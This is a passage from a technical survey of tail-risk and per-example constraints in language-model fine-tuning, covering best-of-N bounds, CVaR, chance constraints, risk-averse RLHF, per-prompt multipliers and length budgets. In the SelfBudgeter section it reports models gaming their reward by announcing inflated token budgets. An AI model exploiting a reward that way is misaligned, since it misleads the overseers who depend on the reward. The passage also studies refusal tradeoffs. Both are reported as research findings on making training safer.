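The strictest of these measures is the largest probability ratio, and best-of-N sampling, a common way of using reward models, limits it to N. In this method, the reference model writes N outputs to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest reward. An output can be returned only if it is among the N samples. If its probability per sample is p, the chance of that is at most N · p, so the method multiplies its probability by at most N. The same limit holds for any class of outputs, however bad the reward model is.

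The KL has its own upper bound. Rank the reference model's outputs by reward and let u be the fraction that score lower. The best of N samples has density N · u^(N−1), as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. This density is also the probability ratio, and the mean of log u under it is −1/N, so the average log ratio is

log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

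For N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For instance, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

Best-of-16 can therefore have twelve times the KL of the policy in the one-in-a-billion example while restricting each output far more tightly. The table's last column shows how common a one-in-a-billion class could become if a developer capped each measure at its best-of-16 value.

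| Measure | Class raised from one in a billion to 1% | Best of 16, at most | Highest frequency of the class under that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.15 nats | 1.84 nats | about 1 in 10 |
| Chi-squared | about 100,000 | 7.3 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| Largest ratio | 10,000,000 | 16 | 1 in 62.5 million |

A limit on the largest ratio still permits every output that the reference model can write, so the protection it gives depends on how safe that model is. If 1% of the reference model's outputs are harmful, best-of-16 could return a harmful one up to about 15% of the time.

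The limit also does not ensure that the selected outputs are good. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows, even when scores are normally distributed, if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the paper's formula gives a peak at roughly N = 90. In real reward-model data with 32 answers per prompt, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

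The same limit is much harder to impose on a policy whose own probabilities have changed in training. An output's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the whole output becomes about 83 million times more likely. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) consider a uniform bound on the ratio unrealistic for good policies that write long outputs, except where the reward depends only on whether the output is right or wrong.

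## What do limits on the worst fraction of outputs guarantee?

Limits on the worst fraction of outputs guarantee that outputs far over budget stay rare, and some also restrict how far over budget those rare outputs can go. None sets a fixed maximum for a single output. The protection is weaker in practice because training estimates the worst fraction from small samples and sometimes measures something other than the outputs users will receive.

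### Quantiles and chance constraints

The quantile Q(q) is the lowest cost c such that at least a fraction q of outputs cost c or less. Suppose a policy produces 100 equally likely outputs. Ninety cost 1, five cost 4, and the other five cost 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40. The mean cost is 2.1 and the 95% quantile is 4.

A chance constraint limits the share of outputs whose cost C exceeds a threshold c:

P(C > c) ≤ p

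A chance constraint requires Q(1 − p) ≤ c. With c = 4 and p = 5%, the example policy just meets this constraint, and it still would if its worst output had a cost of 40 million instead of 40. The constraint therefore limits how often outputs exceed c, but not by how much. But like RePO's target, it doesn't depend on the scale of the cost model, provided the threshold is scaled by the same factor.

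### The mean of the worst outputs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction p of outputs. In the example, the worst 5% cost 100 in total, so the 5% CVaR is 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that gives the same number without ranking the outputs:

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / p }

For the example policy, the expression in braces is 42 at t = 0, 20 at t = 4 and 24 at t = 20. A cost C is never more than t + max(C − t, 0). Averaging both sides over the worst fraction p of outputs shows that the CVaR is at most the expression in braces, since all outputs together have at least as much excess over t as the worst ones alone. When t is the quantile Q(1 − p), only the worst outputs have any excess and the CVaR equals the expression, so the minimum is the CVaR. The formula turns CVaR into an expectation, which a training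 program can estimate from samples while it adjusts t along with the policy.

If the 5% CVaR is at most c, fewer than 5% of outputs exceed c. If 5% or more did, the worst 5% would all exceed c, and so would their mean, which is the CVaR. A CVaR limit therefore controls how often outputs exceed c and by how much on average, but a single output can still far exceed c if it is rare enough.

Entropic risk penalizes large costs more steeply. For a positive number β, it is

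(1/β) · log E[e^(βC)]

The entropic risk is close to the mean cost when β is close to zero, and it approaches the highest possible cost as β grows. Markov's inequality, applied to e^(βC), shows that if the entropic risk is at most ρ, then at most a fraction e^(−β(a − ρ)) of outputs have a cost of a or more. The table compares three limits, each strict enough to ensure that at most 5% of outputs have a cost above 10, assuming that costs cannot be negative.

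| Limit | Highest cost of one output in 1,000 | Highest cost of one output in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint: at most 5% above 10 | No limit | No limit |
| 5% CVaR of at most 10 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Entropic risk of at most 7 (β = 1) | 13.9 | 20.8 |

An average budget of 0.5 would produce the same figures as the CVaR limit. But it would force most outputs to have costs near zero, while the CVaR limit allows every output to have a cost of 10. The entropic limit is much stricter on rare outputs, though its strictness depends on β and the scale of the costs.

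If costs can be negative, a CVaR limit still permits some safety compensation inside the tail. Suppose 99% of outputs have a cost of −10 and the other 1% have a cost of M. The worst 5% then consist of the 1% at M and another 4% at −10, so a 5% CVaR limit of zero allows M to be as high as 40. An average limit of zero would allow M to be as high as 990.

First-order stochastic dominance compares the policy's costs with a reference model's instead of a fixed number. The policy passes if, at every cost threshold, its share of outputs above the threshold is no larger than the reference model's. Equivalently, each quantile of its costs is no higher than the reference model's. This limits how often violations occur and how large they are, and it keeps the policy's mean cost and its CVaR at every level no higher than the reference model's. But if 45% of the reference model's outputs are unsafe, the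 policy can still pass with 45% unsafe outputs.

### Pooled tails and per-prompt tails

A program can select the worst 5% from all outputs to all prompts, or from the outputs to each prompt separately. This choice can greatly change the result. In the first policy below, every output to 1% of prompts counts as 100 toward the budget, and all other outputs count as zero. In the second, every prompt has a 1% chance of an output that counts as 100.

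| Policy | Mean | Pooled 5% CVaR | Average of per-prompt 5% CVaRs | Mean cost of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly outputs all on 1% of prompts | 1 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| Costly outputs spread over all prompts | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

For the first policy, the average of per-prompt CVaRs is no higher than the plain mean. Each bad prompt has a CVaR of 100, but there are 99 good prompts for every bad one, so the average is only 1. Averaging per-prompt CVaRs therefore lets good prompts offset bad ones.

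The average of the per-prompt CVaRs cannot exceed the pooled CVaR. The worst 5% of outputs to each prompt together make up 5% of all outputs, and no 5% can have a higher mean cost than the worst 5%. A limit on the pooled CVaR is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on the average. It still does little to limit outputs to small groups of prompts. If the bad prompts were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the pooled CVaR would be only 0.2, and every output to those prompts would still have a cost of 100.

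### A chance constraint during fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to preserve a model's safety while it learns a new task. They allow fine-tuning to lower the log-probability of at most 5% of recorded safe answers by more than 0.1. A drop of 0.1 makes an answer about 10% less likely.

The share of violations is hard to use in training because it changes in jumps. A tiny change to the model moves an example across the threshold or has no effect at all, so there is no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each example's contribution, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, with a ramp:

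max(1 + β · (C − τ), 0)

C is the drop in an answer's log-probability and τ is the threshold. The ramp is never below zero and is above 1 for every violation, so a mean of at most 5% limits the share of violations to 5%. With their settings, τ = 0.1 and β = 10, the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(C, 0), so training requires the mean of max(C, 0) to be at most 0.005. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with t = 0, the 5% CVaR is then at most 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1. The substitute constraint is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces because it limits the size of violations as well as their frequency.

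At each step, the method calculates the direction that would improve the task fastest and checks how quickly this direction would raise the constrained quantity. If the rate is within what the remaining slack permits, the method uses the direction unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that lowers the rate to the permitted level. It does this without a multiplier that builds up over time. Suppose the model had two parameters, the direction of fastest improvement were (3, 2), and only the second parameter affected the constraint. If the permitted rate were 0.02, the method would use (3, 0.02), and the first parameter would still improve the task at full speed.

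In the main experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 safe answers. They then trained it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful answers to harmful prompts. They used the same 5,000 safe answers for the constraint. Afterwards, each model answered 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier counted the harmful outputs. The table shows the share of outputs that were harmful when the ordinary task was SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

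| Model | Original model | After training on safe answers | After the mixed training, no defense | After the mixed training, with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.430 | 0.350 | 0.546 | 0.340 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.434 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.553 | 0.786 | 0.910 | 0.776 |

The constraint kept each model close to where it was before the mixed training, even though half the new examples were harmful. On SST-2, it reduced accuracy only slightly: the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 95.7% with the constraint and 97.3% without it. The reduction was much larger on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, where accuracy was 26.7% with the constraint and 63.3% without it. The harmful share there was 0.360 with the constraint and 0.637 without it. The constraint also made each training step take about twice as long.

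### Why 78% of outputs could still be harmful

The 5% tolerance applies to deterioration from the model's state before the mixed training, not to the total share of harmful outputs. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful outputs to 78% of the test prompts, which it could do without breaking the constraint because the share was already 79% before the mixed training. Training on the safe answers had raised it from 55%.

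The constraint also applies to a fixed set of recorded answers, not to what the model writes. A long recorded answer typically has a tiny probability, even under a model that handles the prompt well. Fine-tuning could leave that probability unchanged while shifting much of the remaining probability from refusals to harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab list this as a limitation and suggest applying the constraint to the model's own outputs, scored by a reward model.

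Setting the tolerated share at 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% made almost no difference to the 4-billion-parameter model's outputs. The harmful share stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no clear trend. The tolerance in the constraint is therefore a poor guide to the share of harmful outputs.

The comparison with other defenses doesn't show whether limiting the tail made the difference. On SST-2 with the same model, the two closest defenses had harmful shares of 0.363 and 0.371. But none of the other defenses was the same method with an average limit in place of the chance constraint. Testing that version would separate the effect of the tail limit from that of the gradient correction.

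### Dominance over a reference model

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* applies its constraint to the policy's own outputs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from Safe RLHF and replaces the limit on mean cost with a comparison of the whole cost distribution against a reference model's. In each training step, the program scores outputs from both models with a cost model, sorts the costs and compares them quantile by quantile. It requires

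the average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) ≥ κ

where Q_ref and Q_π are the quantiles of the reference model and the policy. The experiments set κ to 10.

This formula counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose the policy lowers the cost by 12 at the lower 90% of quantiles and raises it by 100 at the top 10%. The left side is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the policy passes even though its worst outputs have become much more harmful. According to the paper, a large value "does not by itself certify" dominance, but the deterioration should shrink towards zero as training converges. The constraint does not enforce this decrease.

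A weighted version gives some quantiles more influence than others. Equal weights give the mean, and weighting only the top 10% gives the 10% CVaR. Averages whose weights rise gradually towards the worst outputs are called spectral risk measures. In each case, the policy's risk falls by the weighted improvements minus the weighted deterioration. The constraint guarantees a reduction of κ only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. With CVaR weights, a policy could improve nine tenths of the tail, make the worst tenth far more harmful, and still pass.

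To train the policy, the program gives each output a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. A low-cost output gets more bonuses than a high-cost one, so training makes it more probable. The weights set the size of each quantile's bonus, and a multiplier sets how much the bonuses count relative to the ordinary reward.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. After ordinary fine-tuning, its mean cost was close to zero, so Safe RLHF's limit was set to −10 to make the comparison fair. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over three training runs. The cost model used in training also determined which outputs counted as safe.

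| Method | Share of safe outputs | Mean cost compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | Much higher |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 | About the same |
| RAD, 10% CVaR | 0.97 | Higher |
| RAD, 90% quantile | 0.88 | Higher |

The CVaR version had a worse mean cost than Safe RLHF, but a better tail and less than half as many unsafe outputs. A developer who looked only at mean cost would have chosen Safe RLHF. However, the CVaR version's outputs received lower helpfulness rewards than Safe RLHF's in direct comparisons. Three versions with gradually rising weights produced safe outputs 96% of the time and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

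The quantile version did worse than Safe RLHF on average, and its share of safe outputs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. It was no better than Safe RLHF at the part of the distribution it was meant to improve. One likely reason is that its bonus depends almost entirely on costs near a single point in the ranking, so training gets little information about the rest of the ranking.

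The CVaR version had a smaller advantage when an independent model, GPT-4o mini, judged the outputs. On HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o mini rated the CVaR version better on 28.6% of prompts and Safe RLHF better on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. Those shares varied by several percentage points between runs, so the result is consistent with no difference. The gain in safe outputs may therefore come partly from using the same cost model for training and testing, or it may not carry over to prompts like these.

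### Training on the worst outputs

Another approach is to make the tail as good as possible instead of setting a limit for it. An early example for language models is risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the method samples a batch of prompts, then generates and scores an output for each, but it updates the policy using only the outputs with the lowest scores. Because it ranks the outputs to different prompts together, it optimizes the pooled tail.

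If training used only the worst outputs from the start, the model would see few examples of success. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive text and use the whole batch for the first updates. They then steadily reduce the fraction of the batch they use to a target such as the worst 40% or 20%.

Most tests of the method used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one task, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone, whatever the tone of the opening. On the most negative openings, the mean sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The two trained models' scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A single run with the larger GPT-J gave −1.51 for the ordinary version and −1.11 for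 the risk-averse one. In two other tasks, which required the models to avoid toxic language, the risk-averse models also did better on the most toxic openings.

These figures measure average performance on the hardest prompts, not the worst outputs, so a model could score well on them and still occasionally write a very negative review. The method also slightly raised GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary positive text, from 44.3 to 47.4. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Lowering the target from the worst 40% to the worst 20% raised the mean reward over all test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

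Risk-averse RLHF needs a separate model for each fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the fraction as an input, so a developer can change the fraction without retraining. A small network converts the fraction into adjustments to the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the text.

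Their training uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula in a version for rewards, where the worst outputs are those with the lowest scores. A second network predicts the threshold t for each prompt and fraction. An output with reward r then has a score of

t − max(t − r, 0) / p

If the threshold t is 2 and p = 0.1, every output with a reward of 2 or more scores 2, while an output with a reward of 1.5 scores −3. Training therefore doesn't reward turning a good output into an excellent one, but it strongly penalizes outputs below the threshold. Each output above the threshold pushes it up by one unit and each output below pushes it down by nine, so it settles where 10% of outputs lie below it.

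Liu, Wu and colleagues trained on fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested on fractions between those values. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about harmful subjects. The reward is the negative of the Safe RLHF cost, so higher values mean less harmful outputs.

| Model | Mean reward of the worst 20% | Mean reward of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.70 | −2.26 |
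| Risk-averse RLHF, trained on the worst 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained on the worst 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained on the tested fraction | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.68 | 9.44 |

The single model did as well as separate models trained for each tested fraction. The table also shows that training on nearly the whole distribution can neglect the tail. The model trained on the worst 90% was only about 0.4 points behind the one trained on the worst 10% when the test covered 80% of outputs, but almost three points behind when it covered the worst 20%.

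In this test, a focus on the tail appears to have no downside, but the reward covered only harmlessness, so a model could score highly with harmless but useless outputs. The figures are also averages of per-prompt tails, so they could look good even if a small group of prompts produced mostly harmful outputs. The convergence theorem shows only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement, so training may not find the best policy or meet a given limit.

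### Too few outputs in the tail

A smaller tail gives training fewer outputs to learn from. A batch of 64 outputs contains an average of 0.64 outputs from the worst 1%. The chance that it contains none is 53%, and the chance that it contains exactly one is 34%, so in 87% of batches the program would have at most one tail output from which to estimate the tail's mean and a direction of improvement.

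Rounding can hide that a sample is too small to measure the tail. Liu, Wu and colleagues evaluate each prompt with 64 outputs and round the size of the tail up to a whole number, so the worst 20% is 13 outputs. The worst 1% would be just the worst of the 64 outputs, whether or not it came from the true 1% tail. An evaluation would still produce a number, but a single output cannot show how much worse the rest of the tail is.

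In their error analysis, the bound on the squared error of the threshold's gradient is proportional to 1/p², so it is 100 times as large for a 1% tail as for a 10% tail. Part of the error comes from the limited number of outputs per prompt and part from the limited number of prompts. Generating more outputs to the same prompts reduces only the first part. They trained with eight prompts per step and 32 outputs per prompt, so at 10%, the smallest fraction they used, each prompt had about three outputs in the tail. At 1%, a prompt's 32 outputs would include none from the tail 72% of the time.

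Pooling outputs from different prompts helps, because the 256 outputs in such a step would contain, on average, two or three from the pooled 1% tail. For the same reason, RAD gathers outputs from all its processors before calculating quantiles, and its CVaR version goes no further into the tail than the worst 10%. The constraint in Entesari and Fazlyab's method uses batches of only ten examples. If 5% of examples violated the threshold, about 60% of those batches would contain no violation. Examples below the threshold also contribute to the ramp, which reduces the problem, but the batches still give a noisy estimate of the worst 5%.

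A program can also seek out bad cases instead of waiting for them. Chaudhary and colleagues took their gradual schedule from a reinforcement learning method that also samples difficult conditions more often. Dai and colleagues did something similar by hand when they added prompts that had produced harmful outputs to the next round of Safe RLHF. This gives training more tail outputs, but it also changes the distribution. To estimate the tail for ordinary use, the program must weight each output to correct for how much more often it was sampled. Nobody knows the right correction for prompts that people found by attacking the model.

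## Can training impose a limit on every prompt?

Training can impose a limit on every prompt in the training set. In tests on small models, these limits reduced the worst violations much more than an average budget did. On new prompts, the limit holds only as far as the model generalizes. Training also cannot reduce the probability of a forbidden output to zero.

### One multiplier per example

Hounie and colleagues fine-tune models on a fixed set of examples, each consisting of a prompt and one or more given texts. Every example must keep some loss, such as the negative log-probability of a recommended refusal, below a limit. Each example has its own multiplier, which rises while the loss is over the limit and falls towards zero while the loss is under it.

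Suppose one example is 10 below its limit and another is 5 above. Under an average budget, the shared multiplier falls because the examples are on average 2.5 below their limits. With separate multipliers and a step size of 0.01, the second example's multiplier rises by 0.05, regardless of the first example. Rectified Policy Optimization also stops good examples from offsetting bad ones, but it applies the same weight to every violation, whereas separate multipliers give the most weight to the examples that stay over their limits longest.

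The extra memory is small. A million multipliers at four bytes each need 4 megabytes, and they don't have to be in the graphics processor's memory. In one of Hounie and colleagues' tests, a pass through the data took about 910 seconds with a limit on every prompt and 939 with an average limit, which is well within the normal variation.

A bigger drawback is that a multiplier changes only when its example comes up, so ten passes through the data give it ten updates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs at every step, so the same output rarely comes up twice and cannot build up its own multiplier. A prompt can build one up because it can be reused, but its multiplier then has to depend on the mean cost, or some other statistic, of its outputs.

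Related methods also use fixed examples. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) assigns a multiplier to each pair of a preferred and a rejected output. *Feasible Learning* (2025) drops the separate objective and accepts any model whose loss is small enough on every training example.

### Why the penalty needs a curve

An ordinary multiplier, λ, penalizes every unit of excess at the same rate. With neural networks, there may be no value of λ for which the best-scoring model exactly meets the limit. Suppose a model has a single parameter x between 0 and 1, the reward is x², and the limit is x ≤ 0.5. The best permitted value is 0.5. But the ordinary score, x² − λ(x − 0.5), is highest at x = 1 when λ is below 1 and at x = 0 when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, 0 and 1 tie for the highest score, and 0.5 has the lowest. A mixture of 0 and 1 could meet the limit on average, but a network has only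 one set of parameters.

The augmented Lagrangian, a method from the 1970s, replaces the straight penalty λv, where v is the excess over the limit, with

α · max(v + λ/(2α), 0)² − λ²/(4α)

The number α sets how sharply the penalty curves. The table shows the scores for λ = 1 and α = 2.

| x | Score with straight penalty | Score with curved penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
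| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the curved penalty, 0.5 is the best choice. The weight on an example's loss is now max(λ + 2αv, 0), so a large violation gets a large weight immediately, before its multiplier λ grows.

The theory requires α to be large enough and each policy step to come close to the best possible model. Nobody knows in advance how large α must be, but Hounie and colleagues found that results changed little when they varied it between 1 and 1,000. They take only one step on the model for each update of the multipliers. In their comparison, the curved penalty still lowered the mean violation in the worst 5% of examples from 3.5 to 2.5.

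### Examples that cannot meet the limit

Some limits are impossible to meet. Suppose a prompt appears twice in the data, once labeled safe and once mislabeled unsafe. The unsafe label requires the model to refuse with a probability of at least 0.9, and the safe label requires at most 0.1. Both multipliers would keep rising, and the two examples would increasingly dominate training.

Hounie and colleagues therefore let training relax the limit for an example by an amount u, with a penalty of βu². In the case above, if nothing else in training favors either side, the total penalty is smallest at a refusal probability of 0.5, with each limit relaxed by 0.4. The multipliers stop growing when they reach 2βu, the rate at which the penalty increases with u, which is 8 for β = 10. Unlike a chance constraint, this method penalizes large violations more than small ones.

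The penalty on u can also be linear, at γ per unit. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Everywhere Learning* that this is equivalent to capping every multiplier at γ, which takes one line of code. A linear penalty tends to relax a few limits and leave the rest intact. Removing u from the formula leaves a penalty of γ times the mean of max(v, 0), the same form as in Rectified Policy Optimization.

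Neither cost distinguishes a mislabeled example from a correct one that is rare and difficult. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) describes a version that ignores up to K examples as outliers, and *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) suggests that multipliers under loose limits could help find outliers. Either approach could also pick out an unusual prompt for which the limit matters most.

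Hounie and colleagues tried to remove labeling errors beforehand. For their safety data, they kept only examples judged by more than two people, all of whom agreed. This probably removed many borderline prompts too, so the training data included no limits for cases where people disagree.

### Tests on three tasks

Hounie and colleagues compared limits on every example with an average limit and a fixed penalty on three tasks:

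- In re-ranking, a small model scores ten passages for a search query. The relevant passage must score higher than each of the others by a set margin, and the objective favors short passages.
- In tool calling, a model with one billion parameters chooses whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it cannot help, or answer directly. The right choice must have a high probability and the wrong ones a low probability.
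- In the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model must give a refusal a high probability after unsafe prompts and a low one after safe prompts. The objective keeps it close to a helpful but unsafe reference model.

The table shows the mean violation in the worst 5% of new examples, which is the 5% CVaR.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Limit on every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
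| Tool calling | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The tails were smaller, and the objective was still much better than under the average limit in re-ranking, better in the safety task and about the same in tool calling.

Tightening the average limit did not reduce the worst violations. When Hounie and colleagues raised the required average margin in re-ranking from 50 to 100, the mean violation among the worst 5% of examples stayed between 112 and 145. At the strictest setting, the average example met the limit with 155 to spare, so training had mostly widened margins that were already large.

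They also conclude that larger fixed penalties leave large violations in place, but their figures support this less clearly. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 halved the mean violation in the worst 5%, from 224 to 112, and a penalty of 10 reduced it to 21. The penalty of 10 also had the worst objective of all, about 81, compared with 1.3 for the limit on every example in the same set of runs.

The re-ranking figures exaggerate the practical difference. Only the order of the passages matters, and multiplying every score by 50 would make the violations 50 times as large without changing the order. The models with an average limit had a much wider range of scores. A fairer measure is how often the relevant passage ranked in the top three: 90% of the time with a limit on every example and 81% with the best average limit.

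In tool calling, the average limit let better results on one kind of request make up for worse results on another. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87 for requests it could not fulfill but only 60 for those that needed a follow-up question. With a limit on every example, the scores were 79 and 77.

### The price of refusing every unsafe prompt

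For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues measured refusals on 600 new unsafe prompts and used a cost model to judge responses to a second set of prompts. They measured helpfulness on ordinary instructions by having GPT-5.1 compare each model's outputs with the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means the two models' outputs are equally good.

| Training | Refused | Harmless on the second set | Win rate |
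|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average limit, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average limit, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average limit, strict | 100% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Limit on every example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Slightly relaxed (β = 20) | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Strongly relaxed (β = 5) | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

An average limit can therefore also produce refusals on every test prompt, but it reduced the win rate by about 9 points, compared with 5 for the limit on every example. At intermediate levels of refusal, neither method is clearly better, because the slightly relaxed version of the limit on every example was more helpful than the medium average limit but produced fewer harmless outputs.

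The refusal rates come from a program that counted an output as a refusal if it began with one of a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The program would miss refusals worded differently and could count an output that apologizes and then complies as a refusal.

Strict limits are likely to make a model refuse too often, so Hounie and colleagues also capped the probability of refusing safe prompts. Their helpfulness test uses ordinary instructions, so it gives little information about how the model handles harmless prompts that look dangerous.

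### Limits on given texts

Like Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint, these limits apply only to texts in the dataset. If a particular refusal must have a probability of at least 0.9, all other outputs for that prompt together have a probability of at most 0.1. This is a chance constraint on a single prompt, and it is strong if the required probability is high.

Hounie and colleagues set the limit on the average log-probability per token, so the probability it requires for a whole refusal can be lower than it looks. With a limit of −0.08 per token, for example, a 20-token refusal can have a total log-probability of −1.6, or a probability of about 20%. Many of the other outputs would probably be refusals with different wording, but the limit does not require that.

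Upper limits on the probability of specific texts guarantee less. In the tool-calling task, the model must give certain wrong answers a low probability, but the limit doesn't apply to the same answers worded slightly differently.

### Length budgets fitted to difficulty

For length, several methods give each prompt its own budget based on how hard the model finds it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, sample several answers to each training problem and set the budget at

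p · Lr + (1 − p) · Lmax

Here p is the share of right answers, Lr is their mean length and Lmax is the maximum length. If 75% of the answers are right, with a mean length of 1,000 tokens, and the maximum is 8,000, the budget is 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 8,000 = 2,750 tokens. If no answer is right, the budget is the full 8,000 tokens, so the formula does not restrict the hardest problems.

The budget also depends on chance, because p is estimated from sampled answers. With 20 samples, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the standard error of p in this example is about 0.1, and an error of that size changes the budget by about 700 tokens.

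The budget serves as a reference point for scoring, not as a maximum. For an answer whose length differs from the budget by a fraction d, the score is

- max(0.5 − 0.5d, 0.1) if the answer is right
- min(0.9d − 0.1, −0.1) if it is wrong

With a budget of 2,750 tokens, a right answer scores 0.82 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,750 and 0.1 at 4,950 or more. Wrong answers score higher the longer they are, up to the budget, to encourage more reasoning on problems that the model has not solved. Shen and colleagues then train the model on pairs of answers to favor the one with the higher score.

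In *Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) recalculate the budget at every training step from the answers in the current batch, so it changes as the model improves. If all the answers sampled for a prompt are wrong, the budget is Lmax, the length of the longest one, so none of them can exceed it.

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write down a token budget before it answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a tolerance of 20%, answers of 800 to 1,200 tokens earn a bonus, which is largest at 800 tokens if the answer is right and at 1,200 if it is wrong. Training also penalizes the model for announcing a budget longer than the original model's answer, if the original answer was right. Even so, a right answer of any length scores higher than a wrong one.

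A model can exploit this reward by announcing a larger budget than it needs. With a tolerance of 50%, a correct answer earns the largest bonus at half the budget, so a model that will write 1,000 tokens earns the most by announcing a budget of 2,000. Li, Dong and colleagues saw budgets inflate in this way late in training. They responded by steadily reducing the tolerance from 600% to 10% during training.

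### How closely outputs keep to these budgets

A model can keep most of its outputs near a budget it sets for itself. In the SelfBudgeter version that followed its budgets most closely, 65% of outputs were within 20% of the budget and 96% were within 50%. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the other 4% would have fewer than 500 tokens or more than 1,500.

Other versions, which Li, Dong and colleagues had first trained on harder problems with longer solutions, stayed within 50% of the budget on only 71% to 80% of problems. But their accuracy on the MATH benchmark was higher, at 73% to 74%, compared with about 64% for the versions that kept closer to their budgets.

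Outputs can far exceed a budget that exists only during training. Shen and colleagues capped each training problem's budget at 4,096 tokens. In tests on AIME 2024, where outputs could reach 32,768 tokens, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 10,804 tokens and their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 7,023.

The smaller model's outputs were even slightly longer than before training, but it solved 70% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The method worked as intended on MATH, a set of easier problems. The larger model's outputs became about 59% shorter on the easiest level and 41% shorter on the hardest.

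### New prompts have no multipliers

A multiplier can enforce a limit only on an example in the training set. Whether the limit holds for a new prompt depends on what the model has learned from the training examples. Under the standard Boero and colleagues use, a limit on every training example becomes a chance constraint on new ones. They count a method as successful if, with enough data, the trained model comes close to the best possible objective value and meets the limit on all but a small fraction of new examples.

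One of their examples shows how large the remaining violations can be. The training task is to choose a number as close to 1 as possible that never exceeds x, where x is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The only safe choice is 0, because x can be arbitrarily close to 0. Given N samples of x, the best choice that respects all of them is the smallest sample. The chance that a new x falls below that sample is 1 / (N + 1) on average, or about 0.1% for 1,000 samples.

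The size of the worst violation depends on how rare small values are. If all values are equally likely, the smallest of 1,000 samples is typically around 0.001, so the choice is almost right. If instead the probability of a value below s is e^(−1/s) for small s, the smallest of 1,000 samples is around 0.14, and the smallest of a million is still around 0.07. Using a thousand times as many samples makes violations a thousand times rarer but only halves the size of the worst one.

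Boero and colleagues trace the problem to examples that strongly affect the best solution but rarely appear in the data. The ideal multipliers for these examples are huge. Capping the multipliers makes learning from samples more reliable, but it does so by relaxing the limit for these examples.

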